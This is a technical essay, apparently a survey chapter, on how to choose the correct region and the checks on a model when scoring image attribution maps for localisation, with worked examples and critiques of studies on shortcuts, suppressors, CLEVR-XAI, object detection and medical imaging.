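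Bach and colleagues checked the maps before they measured context. They replaced parts of the image with random content in order of relevance and recorded how fast the class score fell. For the Fisher vector classifier, the score fell faster when they followed LRP's order than when they followed a random one. This is the right kind of evidence because it doesn't involve the boxes, but it is rather weak, since a map can beat a random order and still have a large $b$.

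The Fisher vector classifier had higher ratios in general, especially for boats and aeroplanes. Its maps of boat photographs marked mostly the water below the boat, while the network's maps marked the boat. Average precision on boats was not far apart, at 70.9% for the Fisher vector classifier and 77.2% for the network. Bach and colleagues expected the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water, which is plausible, but they did not test it. When they removed the copyright tag from one photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector map changed completely and the network's map changed very little.

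Part of the difference in ratios could come from the maps. LRP for Fisher vectors spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the pixels the patch covers, so some relevance may fall outside the box. Boxes also contain background. Bach and colleagues mention aeroplanes photographed at take-off, whose slanted bodies leave much of the box filled with sky. Relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the object, so the ratio understates how much the model uses context in those images.

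A classifier can have a low ratio without recognising the object as a person would. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of a sheep's wool and ignored the animal's shape. Its ratio for sheep was low because the wool lies inside the box. Its average precision on sheep was 49.6%, against 74.0% for the network.

### One number read both ways

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained one vision transformer to classify bird photographs and another to help write captions for them, then trained both to classify the birds. They measured the background fraction, the share of a map's importance outside the bird's outline, which is 1 minus mass accuracy. They write that lower values indicate "stronger saliency within object regions", which is a claim about the map, and "reduced reliance on background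 context", which is a claim about the model.

The study computed two kinds of attribution map. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers and is the same for every class, while the gradient-weighted version depends on the class. The study also masked image patches step by step, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence.

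| Map and first training stage | Background fraction | Area, most important first | Area, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted, classification | 0.685 | 0.176 | 0.772 |
| Gradient-weighted, captions | 0.614 | 0.133 | 0.705 |
| Attention rollout, classification | 0.612 | 0.120 | 0.782 |
| Attention rollout, captions | 0.564 | 0.090 | 0.714 |

Both kinds of map give a lower background fraction after caption training. But for the network trained only on classification, the two kinds of map differ by 0.073, which is about as much as the two networks differ (0.071 with one kind of map and 0.048 with the other). With a larger transformer, the networks differed by 0.059 on the gradient-weighted maps and only 0.006 on attention rollout. The size of the supposed change in the model therefore depends heavily on the choice of map.

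The masking tests don't settle which maps are more faithful. After caption training, confidence falls faster when the most important patches are masked first, which Kibria and Lafond interpret as better faithfulness. But it also falls faster when the least important patches are masked first, and a network that is just more sensitive to missing patches would show both effects. The gap between the two areas, which that sensitivity affects less, shrinks slightly after caption training, from 0.595 to 0.572 for the gradient-weighted maps. On a second dataset, of cats and dogs, it grows from 0.400 to 0.445.

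Both networks classified about 85% of the birds correctly. Kibria and Lafond leave open whether caption training makes the network more robust to changes in the data. Testing the networks on birds in unfamiliar surroundings would show more directly whether one of them relies less on the background.

### Comparing a model with other models

The background fraction requires an outline of the object, and some shortcuts have no outline. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replace the expected region with the maps of other models. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a model uses features linked to a sensitive attribute such as sex. It needs three models with the same architecture:

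- the test model, which may have learned the shortcut;
- a balanced model, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute gives little or no information about the label;
- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself.

OSCAR divides each attribution map into regions, such as the cells of a grid, and ranks them by mean importance. It then takes each region's median rank over the test set, which gives one profile per model. A regression removes the part of the test profile and the attribute profile that the balanced profile can explain. The main result is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the two remainders. If it is high, the test model differs from the balanced model in the same regions as the attribute model does.

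In one experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The test model's training set had 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men, and 25 images each of non-blond women and blond men. With a ResNet-50, the partial correlation was about 0.96. This is unsurprising, since hair colour and gender agreed in 99.5% of the training images, so the test model was almost learning to predict gender. The intermediate cases are more informative. As Achara and colleagues raised the share of non-blond women and blond men to 40%, accuracy rose for the group the model classified worst, and the partial correlation fell below zero. On chest X-rays, where the attribute was the patient's sex, it fell towards zero.

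Simple classifiers could predict gender about equally well from the late features of the test model and the balanced model. The partial correlation is therefore a better indicator of the shortcut than the presence of gender information is.

Achara and colleagues also used the regions to adjust the network's late feature maps, weakening them where the test model resembled the attribute model and strengthening them where it resembled the balanced model. On the celebrity photographs, the ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to other places in the image, accuracy averaged 21.1%. This is good evidence that the regions mattered to the network. On the X-rays, the gain was small for a ResNet-50 (25.9% to 30.3%), and an InceptionV3 did slightly worse than before.

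The balanced model helps with the problem of $b$. If an attribution method favours the centre or the edges in every network, all three profiles contain the same bias, and the regression removes much of it. The regression can't recover evidence that the maps miss entirely, and Achara and colleagues acknowledge that poor maps would undermine the test. The correlation measures where the profiles agree, not how much evidence lies there, so 0.96 does not estimate any share of the evidence. The test also needs roughly aligned images, so it works for cropped faces and X-rays but not for ordinary photographs.

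### Training a model for a higher score

If a low score reveals a bad model, it is tempting to train the model until the score is high. This is explanation-guided training. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, add a localisation term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}=-s$$

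Training minimises the total loss, which pushes mass accuracy $s$ up, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. This version of the localisation term, called the energy loss, works with any attribution map that has a usable gradient and doesn't require the map to fill the box. An alternative, the $L_1$ loss, penalises every difference between the map and a completely filled box.

On the PASCAL VOC photographs, boxes for 25 training images raised mass accuracy by up to 23.0 percentage points and lowered the F1 score for classification by 0.3 points. The energy loss gave the best mass accuracy, and the $L_1$ loss generally gave the best IoU. Each loss did best on the metric it resembles, which is a reason not to treat either metric as an independent check on the training.

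Raising mass accuracy usually lowered classification performance somewhat. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs contain the same helpful backgrounds as the training photographs, so a network that stops using them has a harder task. The drop would then be a sign that the network had changed, but a second training objective can also lower classification performance by competing with the first.

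### Did the model change, or only the map?

During training, the loss rewards an increase in $s=\rho+b$ equally whether it comes from $\rho$, with the model relying more on the object, or from $b$, with the map moving to the object while the model keeps using the background.

An attribution map can change even when the model's scores do not. For example, a classifier's score for "duck" might be $o+w$, where $o$ measures evidence from the duck and $w$ measures evidence from the water. Both are 1 when present and 0 when absent. Gradient × Input gives each an importance of 1, so mass accuracy is 0.5. If training then replaces $w$ with $\min(2w,1)$, which a single ReLU can compute, the scores with and without water stay the same. But the new term is flat at $w=1$, so its gradient there is zero and the water disappears from the map.

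| Classifier | Importance of duck, water | Mass accuracy | Score with water | Score without water | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, $o+w$ | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the map changed, $o+\min(2w,1)$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The model changed, $2o$ | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Mass accuracy is the same in the last two rows, but the score without water differs. An evaluator can therefore tell the cases apart by editing the object and the background before and after training, or by measuring accuracy on images where the background no longer fits the label. A second attribution method that the training didn't use can also help. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero would still give the water an importance of 1 in the middle row, because it follows the whole path from $w=0$ to $w=1$.

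Rao and colleagues ran a background test on Waterbirds-100. In its training images, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either. The team used boxes for 1% of the training images and averaged the results over four runs. For waterbirds on land, the hardest group, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with the $L_1$ loss.

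They also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the loss rewarded importance outside the bird's box. Accuracy on the same group rose from 56.6% to 62.8% with the energy loss. Bird and background always agree in the training images, so the two tasks have identical training labels and differ only in which side of the box the loss rewards. On photographs of waterbirds on land, the network guided to the bird predicted "water" in 56.1% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the network guided to the background. The guidance therefore changed the network's predictions as well as its maps.

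The network guided to the bird still got 43.9% of these photographs wrong, so a high mass accuracy after such training would not mean that the network had stopped using the background.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, studied whether better maps and better generalisation go together. In their artificial dataset, the class depends on whether an image contains one cross or two. A small box also indicates the class in the training images by appearing in one bottom corner or the other, but the corners are swapped in the test images. The ordinary network got every test image wrong, as a network that relies on the box would.

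Several kinds of guided training prevented this, and their maps moved from the box to the crosses. Viviano and colleagues also trained a control network on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses, so it could not learn the box. It classified the test images well, yet its average Integrated Gradients map still marked the box. Perhaps the network reacted to the unfamiliar box by a similar amount in both classes, which would affect its scores but not their ranking. Or the map may have been wrong. In either case, an evaluator who judged the model by this map would have rejected a network that generalised well.

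On this dataset, overlap with the crosses still correlated with test performance across the networks, but this wasn't the case on medical images. Viviano and colleagues built tasks from X-ray collections in which a disease was correlated with the hospital or the direction of the X-ray view, then changed the correlation for the test. Training with experts' masks often improved performance under this change, but performance was not strongly related to how much the maps overlapped with the masks. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location, which seems likely for hospitals and views because they can affect the whole image.

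### The brain tumour study

Akter and colleagues never used the expected region to train their second network, so its higher localisation scores are not a direct result of training for high scores. The penalty they added, called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), compares the maps of original and transformed slices and rewards differences from the maps of other slices in the same batch.

They divided the slices into five folds, keeping each patient's slices in the same fold. Each fold served once as the test set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the folds.

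| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Mass accuracy | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

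Insertion restores pixels in the map's order of importance, and deletion removes them in that order. Both scores are the area under the curve of the class probability as the pixels change. Region removal (IROF) instead removes groups of neighbouring pixels, 70 per slice, and uses the area above the curve.

Insertion improved by 0.05 and deletion worsened by 0.05, so the difference between them is 0.37 for both networks. A network that keeps a higher class probability on damaged slices would produce this pattern even if its maps were just as good as the other network's. Both measures are computed by running the network that the map explains, so they can't separate a change in the map from a change in the network.

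The results by tumour type have a similar problem. The ordinary network recognised pituitary tumours well, although its maps hardly marked them. Its deletion score for these tumours was 0.07 and its region removal score 0.91, both excellent, but its insertion score was only 0.43, so the probability of a pituitary tumour also recovered slowly. For meningiomas, another tumour type, insertion was 0.96 and deletion 0.69, so the probability of a meningioma was high almost throughout both tests. Perhaps the network tends to call any badly damaged slice a meningioma. If so, the pituitary probability would collapse whichever pixels were removed first, and the excellent scores would not show that the maps correctly mark evidence outside the tumour. Repeating the tests with the pixels in random order would show how much of the result is due to the maps.

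The network could still plausibly be looking outside the tumour, since Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, had already predicted the tumour type from these data without the tumour. A slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour probably passes through the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy alone could identify the type. Their result does not show that the networks in the later study learned to do this.

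Akter and colleagues conclude only that CGC raised the average localisation scores without a consistent gain in faithfulness. They don't claim that CGC is better for medical imaging in general or that the small rise in accuracy is real. They used one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed. They also didn't measure how consistent the maps became, which CGC directly trains for. They recommend that other studies report this consistency separately from localisation and faithfulness.

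The tumour outlines would allow a more direct test of the two networks. An evaluator could cover the tumour in each test slice, separately cover an equally large patch of healthy tissue as a control, and compare the drops in the class score. If covering the tumour lowered the CGC network's score clearly more than the ordinary network's, and covering the control patch did not, the CGC network's higher mass accuracy would at least partly reflect a change in the model.

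## Which region should count as correct in each setting?

Before marking a region, an evaluator has to decide what makes a part of an image important. Researchers use three definitions. A part can be important because the model's output depends on it, because it carries information about the label, or because a person would cite it as a reason. All three usually select the zebra in a clear photograph of one, but they can give different answers even for a linear model with two inputs.

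### An input that helps without carrying information

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a very simple example, in which a model has to recover a signal $s$ from two inputs:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad \hat s=x_1-x_2$$

In an image, $x_1$ could be the brightness of a patch on the object, which depends on the object's class ($s$) and the lighting ($d$), and $x_2$ could be the brightness of a background patch, which depends only on the lighting. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ removes the lighting and leaves the class. The background patch is a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the label but the model uses it to cancel noise in the object patch.

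Suppose $s$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both classes. The model then classifies every image correctly.

| | Object patch $x_1$ | Background patch $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0 |
| Best accuracy from this patch alone | 84% | 50% |
| Model's accuracy with this patch set to 0 | 50% | 84% |

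Both patches are important if importance means that the output depends on them, but only the object patch is if it means containing information about the label. A person would probably cite the object patch too.

The choice of definition changes a map's score. An image with $s=1$ and $d=-0.5$ has $x_1=0.5$, $x_2=-0.5$ and an output of 1. The gradient has the same size for both patches, so the gradient map has a mass accuracy of 0.5 on the object patch. The Shapley values also split the importance equally if the evaluator replaces a missing patch with random values drawn independently of the other patch.

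If the replacement values instead have to fit the visible patch, the object patch alone gives an expected output of $\tanh(0.5)=0.46$, and the background patch alone gives 0. The Shapley value of the background patch is ½(1 − 0.46) = 0.27, which leaves 0.73 for the object patch. Another map, the activation pattern, uses the covariance between each input and the model's output. This covariance is 1 for the object patch and 0 for the background patch, so the map has a mass accuracy of 1.

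None of these maps is wrong by its own definition. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the two ways of filling in missing values depends on the application. Filling in random values keeps the attribution "true to the model" but, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out, tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in practice.

### The case for each definition

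Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They think readers of attribution maps assume this. One of their examples is a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex is "important" may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease or, knowing that it doesn't, may wrongly distrust the model.

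*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) notes that a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute may be either exploiting it or removing its influence from other inputs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a variable that does predict the label but may stop doing so in new data.

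Deletion tests don't settle the dispute. A deletion test would confirm that the background patch matters, because setting it to 0 lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%. Haufe and colleagues object that such tests don't account for how the inputs are related. If the lighting in the room changes, both patches change together and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits one patch without the other.

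However, someone debugging the model needs to know about the background patch. Suppose a shadow falls on the background but not on the object and lowers $x_2$ by 3. The output is then $s+3$, and the model assigns every image to the positive class. A map that left out the background patch would not show the cause. Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging.

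Association with the label also depends only on the data, so it is the same for every model trained on them. It can show that a watermark predicts "horse", but not that a particular model uses the watermark. Wilming and colleagues suggest taking the features that are both associated with the label and marked by a conventional attribution method. This would keep a shortcut and drop a suppressor, but it would also drop features that are informative only in combination. For example, if the label is whether two patches have the same colour, and all colours are equally common, neither patch alone is associated with the label.

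Their benchmark shows how much the definition matters. Its images have a class signal in the left half and a distracting pattern that overlaps part of the signal and also covers the upper right corner. The correct region was the signal. Linear classifiers trained on these images used the upper right corner to cancel the distraction. Activation patterns came close to a perfect score. Most other methods, including the plain gradient, marked the upper right corner. For a linear model, the gradient is exactly the model's weights, so it lost points for marking a corner the model did use, because the correct region was defined from the data.

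Real images can contain suppressors too, possibly including the watermark in the balanced training images of Clark and colleagues. *EXACT* (2024) describes how pixels outside an object can become suppressors when smoothing makes the noise in neighbouring pixels similar.

The region people would cite is the easiest to obtain, because object outlines already exist for many datasets. It suits evaluators who want to know whether users will find a map convincing. It doesn't suit a test of faithfulness, because a model may use a real pattern that experts don't know about. Experts may then reject a correct explanation, as Haufe and colleagues point out.

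If the goal is to test whether a map describes a model, the correct region is the evidence the model used, including suppressors. The region associated with the label is a better choice for learning about the data, for example to find new signs of a disease. An evaluator can avoid part of the dispute by choosing a task in which nothing outside the region could help the model.

### Questions about rendered scenes

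CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, aims to provide such a task. It contains 10,000 computer-generated images, each showing three to ten simple objects at random positions on a plain grey surface. Each object has one of three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. A network receives an image and a question about it, and chooses one of 28 answers. The plain surface is meant to carry no information about the answer. The question determines which objects matter, so the same image can have different correct regions for different questions.

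The 39,761 simple questions ask for one attribute of one object, such as the material of the tiny cyan sphere. Each has two masks, one for the target object and one for all objects. The 100,000 complex questions can involve comparisons, counting and spatial relations, and several objects may matter. CLEVR generates each question from a short program, and Arras and colleagues use the program's steps to define the masks.

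One of their examples amounts to a question such as "Is there another object the same size as the shiny sphere?" The program runs as follows:

1. Select the shiny objects, which include a small brown sphere and a large purple cylinder.
2. Select the sphere among them.
3. Confirm that there is exactly one such sphere.
4. Select the other objects of the same size, which are a small grey cube, a small purple cylinder and a small cyan cube.

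The table shows the masks these steps produce. The last column gives the mass accuracy of an invented map that puts 40% of its importance on the sphere, 15% on each of the other three small objects, 10% on the large cylinder and 5% on the background.

| Mask | Rule | Objects in the example | Mass accuracy of the invented map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Objects that the program has to identify as the only one of their kind | Sphere | 0.40 |
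| Last non-empty set | The unique objects and the last set of objects that any step returns | Sphere and the three other small objects | 0.85 |
| Union | Every object that any step returns | The same four objects and the large cylinder | 0.95 |
| All objects | Every object in the image | Every object | 0.95 |

The answer is "yes" because of the other small objects, but the unique mask leaves them out, so a map that marks them would lose points for showing evidence that a correct solution needs. Whether the large cylinder should count is less clear. A network that follows the program checks the cylinder's shape before ruling it out, but the trained network may use another method, such as looking directly for a shiny sphere, that can ignore the cylinder.

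### How the mask changes the scores

Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, which combines a small convolutional network with a language component and compares positions in the image. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. The next table gives the mean mass accuracy of several methods on complex questions that the network answered correctly. It excludes questions that ask for a count and questions where the answer is that no such object exists.

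| Method | Unique | Last non-empty set | Union | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

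As the mask grows, mass accuracy can't fall, because each mask contains the one before it, but rank accuracy can, because it also includes more of the map's pixels.

Arras and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods hardly depends on the mask, which is true of most of the table, but the best methods change places. Integrated Gradients scores 0.11 lower than Excitation Backprop with the unique mask but slightly higher with the union. It puts 20% of its importance on objects in the union but not in the unique mask, compared with 8% for Excitation Backprop. If the network uses those objects, Integrated Gradients may be more accurate than its score on the unique mask suggests.

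Comparing scores on the two masks also shows whether a method wrongly highlights other objects or the background. On simple questions, Integrated Gradients has a mean mass accuracy of 0.71 on the target and 0.97 on all objects, so about 73% of the importance it places on objects is on the right one. For guided backpropagation, the figures are 0.58 and 0.72, or about 81%. Guided backpropagation is therefore slightly better at distinguishing the target from other objects, and Integrated Gradients scores higher on the target only because it places less importance on the background.

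That advantage may have little to do with the network. Integrated Gradients gives little importance to pixels that resemble its reference image. The reference that scored best was the average colour of the training images, a grey probably close to that of the surface. With a black reference, mass accuracy on the target fell from 0.71 to 0.27. Arras and colleagues chose the version of each method that scored best on this mask, so all the results are best cases.

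Mass accuracy also depends on object size. When the target covered more than 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels, the plain gradient's mass accuracy on simple questions rose from 0.49 to 0.82, and Grad-CAM's rose from 0.09 to 0.29.

### What CLEVR-XAI still assumes

The masks come from the question, so an evaluator still has to show that the trained network uses the objects in them. Arras and colleagues looked at questions about colour, which they think can be answered only from the target. The three best methods scored at most 0.02 higher on these questions than on all simple questions. Arras and colleagues take this as evidence that the network mainly uses the target. But the check relies on the same attribution maps that the benchmark is supposed to test.

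The network's accuracy is better evidence that it uses the target. The colours are random, so a network that ignored the target would guess its colour correctly only about one time in eight. Answering nearly all such questions correctly requires information from the target. But the network might also use something else. Arras and colleagues mention shadows, which can reveal an object's shape but lie outside the masks.

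The grey surface could also be a suppressor. The direction of the light varies between images, and the surface shows how the light falls. A network could use this information to correct an object's apparent colour, just as the linear model used its background patch. The surface would then be part of the evidence the network uses, although it carries no information about the answer.

Because a program generates the scenes, an evaluator can test these possibilities by rendering new scenes instead of cutting up images. Changing the target's colour should change the answer. Removing the other objects or changing the light should leave the answer and its score nearly the same. If removing the other objects lowers the score considerably, a perfect map would have a mass accuracy below 1 on the target.

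The evidence a network uses may also vary between questions. On simple questions, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when only those the network answered with a probability above 0.99999 were included. Arras and colleagues suggest that an uncertain network may consider several objects. If so, the lower scores on the other questions partly reflect the evidence the network used rather than errors in the attribution maps.

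### Photographs with one object, several objects or a scene

For a photograph with one main object, the area inside the object's outline is the correct region only if the class score disappears when the object is removed and remains when the background is changed.

If a photograph shows several zebras, a classifier's score for "zebra" can come from any of them, so the region should include all of them. The evaluator can cover each zebra separately and then all of them together. If the score drops only when all of them are covered, any one zebra is enough, and how to divide the credit among them depends on the definition of importance. Mass accuracy on the combined region avoids this problem, but IoU penalises a map that marks only one animal.

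A scene classifier has no single object to find. The evidence for "kitchen" may be spread over nearly the whole picture, so even a uniform map would have a high mass accuracy. Marking something that should not matter, such as a dog in the kitchen, is more useful. If removing the dog leaves the score for "kitchen" unchanged, the evaluator can divide the dog's share of the map's total importance by its share of the image area. A faithful map has a ratio close to 0.

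### Parts of an object

If a model recognises birds by their beaks, an outline of the whole bird is too large a region to count as correct. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) address this in *FunnyBirds*, using computer-generated birds from which they can remove a single part, such as the beak. They record how the model's output changes and use this to give each part a reference importance. They then compare that with the importance an explanation assigns to the part.

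The correct answer is then a set of weights for the parts. Suppose the class score falls by 4 without the beak, by 1 without the wings, and not at all without the tail. A map that marks only the wings would have a mass accuracy of 1 on the bird, but it would rank the parts wrongly. A rank correlation between the score drops and the importance the map gives each part would show the error. As with objects and backgrounds, the drops can understate a part's importance when either of two parts is enough to support the class.

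Another option is to decide during data generation which part determines the class. Arras and colleagues describe an earlier dataset of artificial flowers in which the classes differ mainly in the colour of the petals or the stem. The evaluator can use that part as the correct region after checking that changing its colour changes the model's prediction.

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, work with object parts in real photographs. They find a direction in a network's inner layers that represents a concept such as "wheel", keep only the LRP relevance in that direction, and trace it back to the pixels. They compute the share of positive relevance that falls on the annotated wheels. They state that this measure assumes the network uses the wheel itself to detect the concept.

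The score may be low here because the map is wrong, the direction does not represent wheels properly, or the network infers wheels from the body of the car. Covering the wheels and measuring the change along the "wheel" direction would test the last possibility.

### One detection among several

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with class probabilities. If a street scene contains five cars, an evaluator has to specify which output the map explains. Motzkus and colleagues distinguish between explaining the whole input, a selection of detections and a single detection. The correct region includes all five cars when the map explains the whole input, but only the car in the box when it explains a single detection. In that case, importance on the other four cars is an error unless they affect the detection.

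Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues studied this problem in images from robot workplaces in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024). An explanation of a detection has to cover both what the object is and where it is. They propose D-Deletion, a version of the deletion test that combines faithfulness with localisation, and report that it works well when a scene contains several objects of the same class. In such a scene, an ordinary deletion test could follow the highest score for "car" anywhere in the image, and that score might stay high after the chosen car has been deleted.

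The check on the detector should test the same detection that the map explains. The evaluator covers the chosen car, leaves the others visible, and confirms that the chosen car's box disappears. Covering the other cars instead should change neither that box nor its class probability. The position of the box and the class may depend on different pixels. A car's outer edges could determine the size of the box while its front determines the class, so a single map for both should be scored against the whole car.

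### Phrases that describe an image

*Q-GroundCAM* (Rajabi and Košecká, 2024) computed Grad-CAM maps for four vision-language models that rate how well a phrase matches an image. It scored the maps against boxes around the things that the phrases describe, then used the scores to rate the models, which assumes that the maps are accurate.

One of their metrics is the inside/outside ratio. With $I$ as the importance inside the box and $O$ as the importance outside it, the metric is the sigmoid of $\log(I/O)$. This simplifies to

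$$\frac{1}{1+O/I}=\frac{I}{I+O}$$

which is mass accuracy. The table gives the results on phrases from Flickr30K Entities, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Model | Pointing game | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, base version | 60.08% | 0.43 |
| BLIP, large version | 71.43% | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 75.41% | 0.44 |
| ALBEF, trained with boxes | 87.69% | 0.62 |

The first three models differ by 15 points in the pointing game but hardly at all in mass accuracy. Unlike the others, the CLIP maps come from a variant of Grad-CAM. ALBEF is clearly ahead on both metrics, but its training included a loss that rewards importance inside annotated boxes and penalises it outside. Its lead therefore shows that this training worked on the maps, but not whether the model relies more on the described object.

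The correct region is less obvious when a phrase describes a relation, such as "wifi router to the right of television". If the task is to find the thing described, the answer is the router. But a model can't confirm that the phrase is true without the television, so both objects are part of the evidence. Rajabi and Košecká separately test the full phrase, the router, and the television.

An evaluator can check what the model uses by changing the phrase. If the score stays the same when "right" becomes "left", the model probably ignores the relation, and the television may contribute only because the phrase names it. If the score also stays the same without the word "television", there is little reason to include the television in the correct region. Making the same changes to the image would confirm the result.

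### Medical findings

Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines of findings on chest X-rays. They also measured human experts' performance on the same task, which gives a realistic upper limit because experts disagree about where a finding ends. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the experts. The gap between Grad-CAM and the experts was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes.

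Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline tests whether a doctor can use the map to locate a finding. For that purpose, the outline is the correct region, and a low score is a good reason not to use the map. The comparison doesn't show whether the map describes the classifier correctly, because chest X-ray classifiers can rely on markers and other differences between hospitals. An accurate map of such a classifier would miss the finding.

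Even a classifier that works properly may use tissue outside the radiologist's outline. For example, it might judge whether one lung is unusually dense by comparing it with the other. The healthy lung is then a suppressor, because it shows what is normal for that patient. A radiologist may make the same comparison but would outline only the diseased area.

To test faithfulness, the evaluator should first compare the effect of covering the finding with that of covering healthy tissue, as suggested for the brain tumour study. The model's score should also stay high when the tissue around the finding comes from another patient.

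### When the answer is that something is absent

Like the absent boxes in SMERF, a missing object has no pixels to mark. If the question is "Is there a red cube?" and the answer is "no", the network has to determine that none of the objects is a red cube. Adding a red cube almost anywhere would change the answer, but covering any single object would leave it at "no". An occlusion map could be close to zero everywhere, so mass accuracy would be undefined.

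Arras and colleagues exclude these questions from their evaluation of complex questions. Their rule of taking the mask from the last non-empty set of objects shows the difficulty. If no other object is the same size as the shiny sphere, the last step of the program returns nothing, so the mask falls back on the sphere. The sphere is relevant because its size determines what the network has to look for, but the answer also depends on every other object being a different size.

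Counting questions involve absence too. The answer "three" depends on the three objects and on there being no fourth, so a mask of the three objects covers only the visible part of the evidence.

An absence can have a location in other kinds of data. A list of a patient's symptoms may contain the entry "no fatigue", and an attribution method can mark that entry as evidence against flu. An image can also show an absence in a known place, such as a gap in a row of teeth. The gap is a reasonable region to count as correct if filling it changes the prediction.

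In most other cases, the evaluator should not compute a localisation score. A better test is to add the missing object in several places and compute the map for "present" each time. If the prediction changes to "present", the map should mark the added object wherever it is. This tests the attribution method on the same model, but it doesn't provide a correct map for the original image.

### The region and the check for each setting

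In the table, a low score counts against the map only if the model has passed the check. The check is easier for planted shortcuts and grids because the evaluator controls the training data or the test image.

| Setting | Correct region | Check on the model | Suitable metric | What a low score means after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with one object | Object's outline | The class score disappears without the object and survives on other backgrounds | Mass accuracy, compared with control maps | The map marks background that the model hardly uses |
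| Several objects of one class, image classifier | All objects of the class together | The score disappears only when all of them are covered, and survives on other backgrounds | Mass accuracy or pointing game | The map marks the surroundings |
| Scene recognition | An object that should not matter | Removing the object leaves the scene score unchanged | The object's share of importance divided by its share of the image | The map correctly leaves out the object |
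| Object parts | Each part, weighted by its effect on the score | Removing parts one at a time and in pairs gives consistent effects | Rank correlation between effects and importance | The map gets the order of the parts wrong |
| One detection by an object detector | The detected object, without others of its class | Covering this object removes its box, and covering the others does not | Mass accuracy, with a deletion test for the same detection | The map marks other objects or the background |
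| Question about a rendered scene | Objects needed for the answer | Changing these objects changes the answer, and removing the others does not | Mass accuracy on these objects and on all objects | The map marks the wrong objects or the background |
| Phrase that describes an image | The object described, or both objects if the model uses their relation | Changing the objects or the relation lowers the score | Mass accuracy | The map marks something that the phrase doesn't require |
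| Medical finding | Radiologist's outline | Covering the finding lowers the score, covering healthy tissue does not, and the score survives with other surrounding tissue | Mass accuracy, or pointing game for small findings | The map marks tissue that the model hardly uses |
| Absence | Usually none | Adding the object changes the answer | None for the original image | A score has no clear meaning |
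| Planted shortcut | The shortcut | The prediction follows the shortcut, and a comparison model ignores it | Difference in mass accuracy between the two models | The map doesn't respond to the model's use of the shortcut |
| Grid of photographs | The cell that shows the class | Swapping the other photographs leaves the score unchanged, or the network has no connections to them | Grid score | The map marks cells that don't affect the score |
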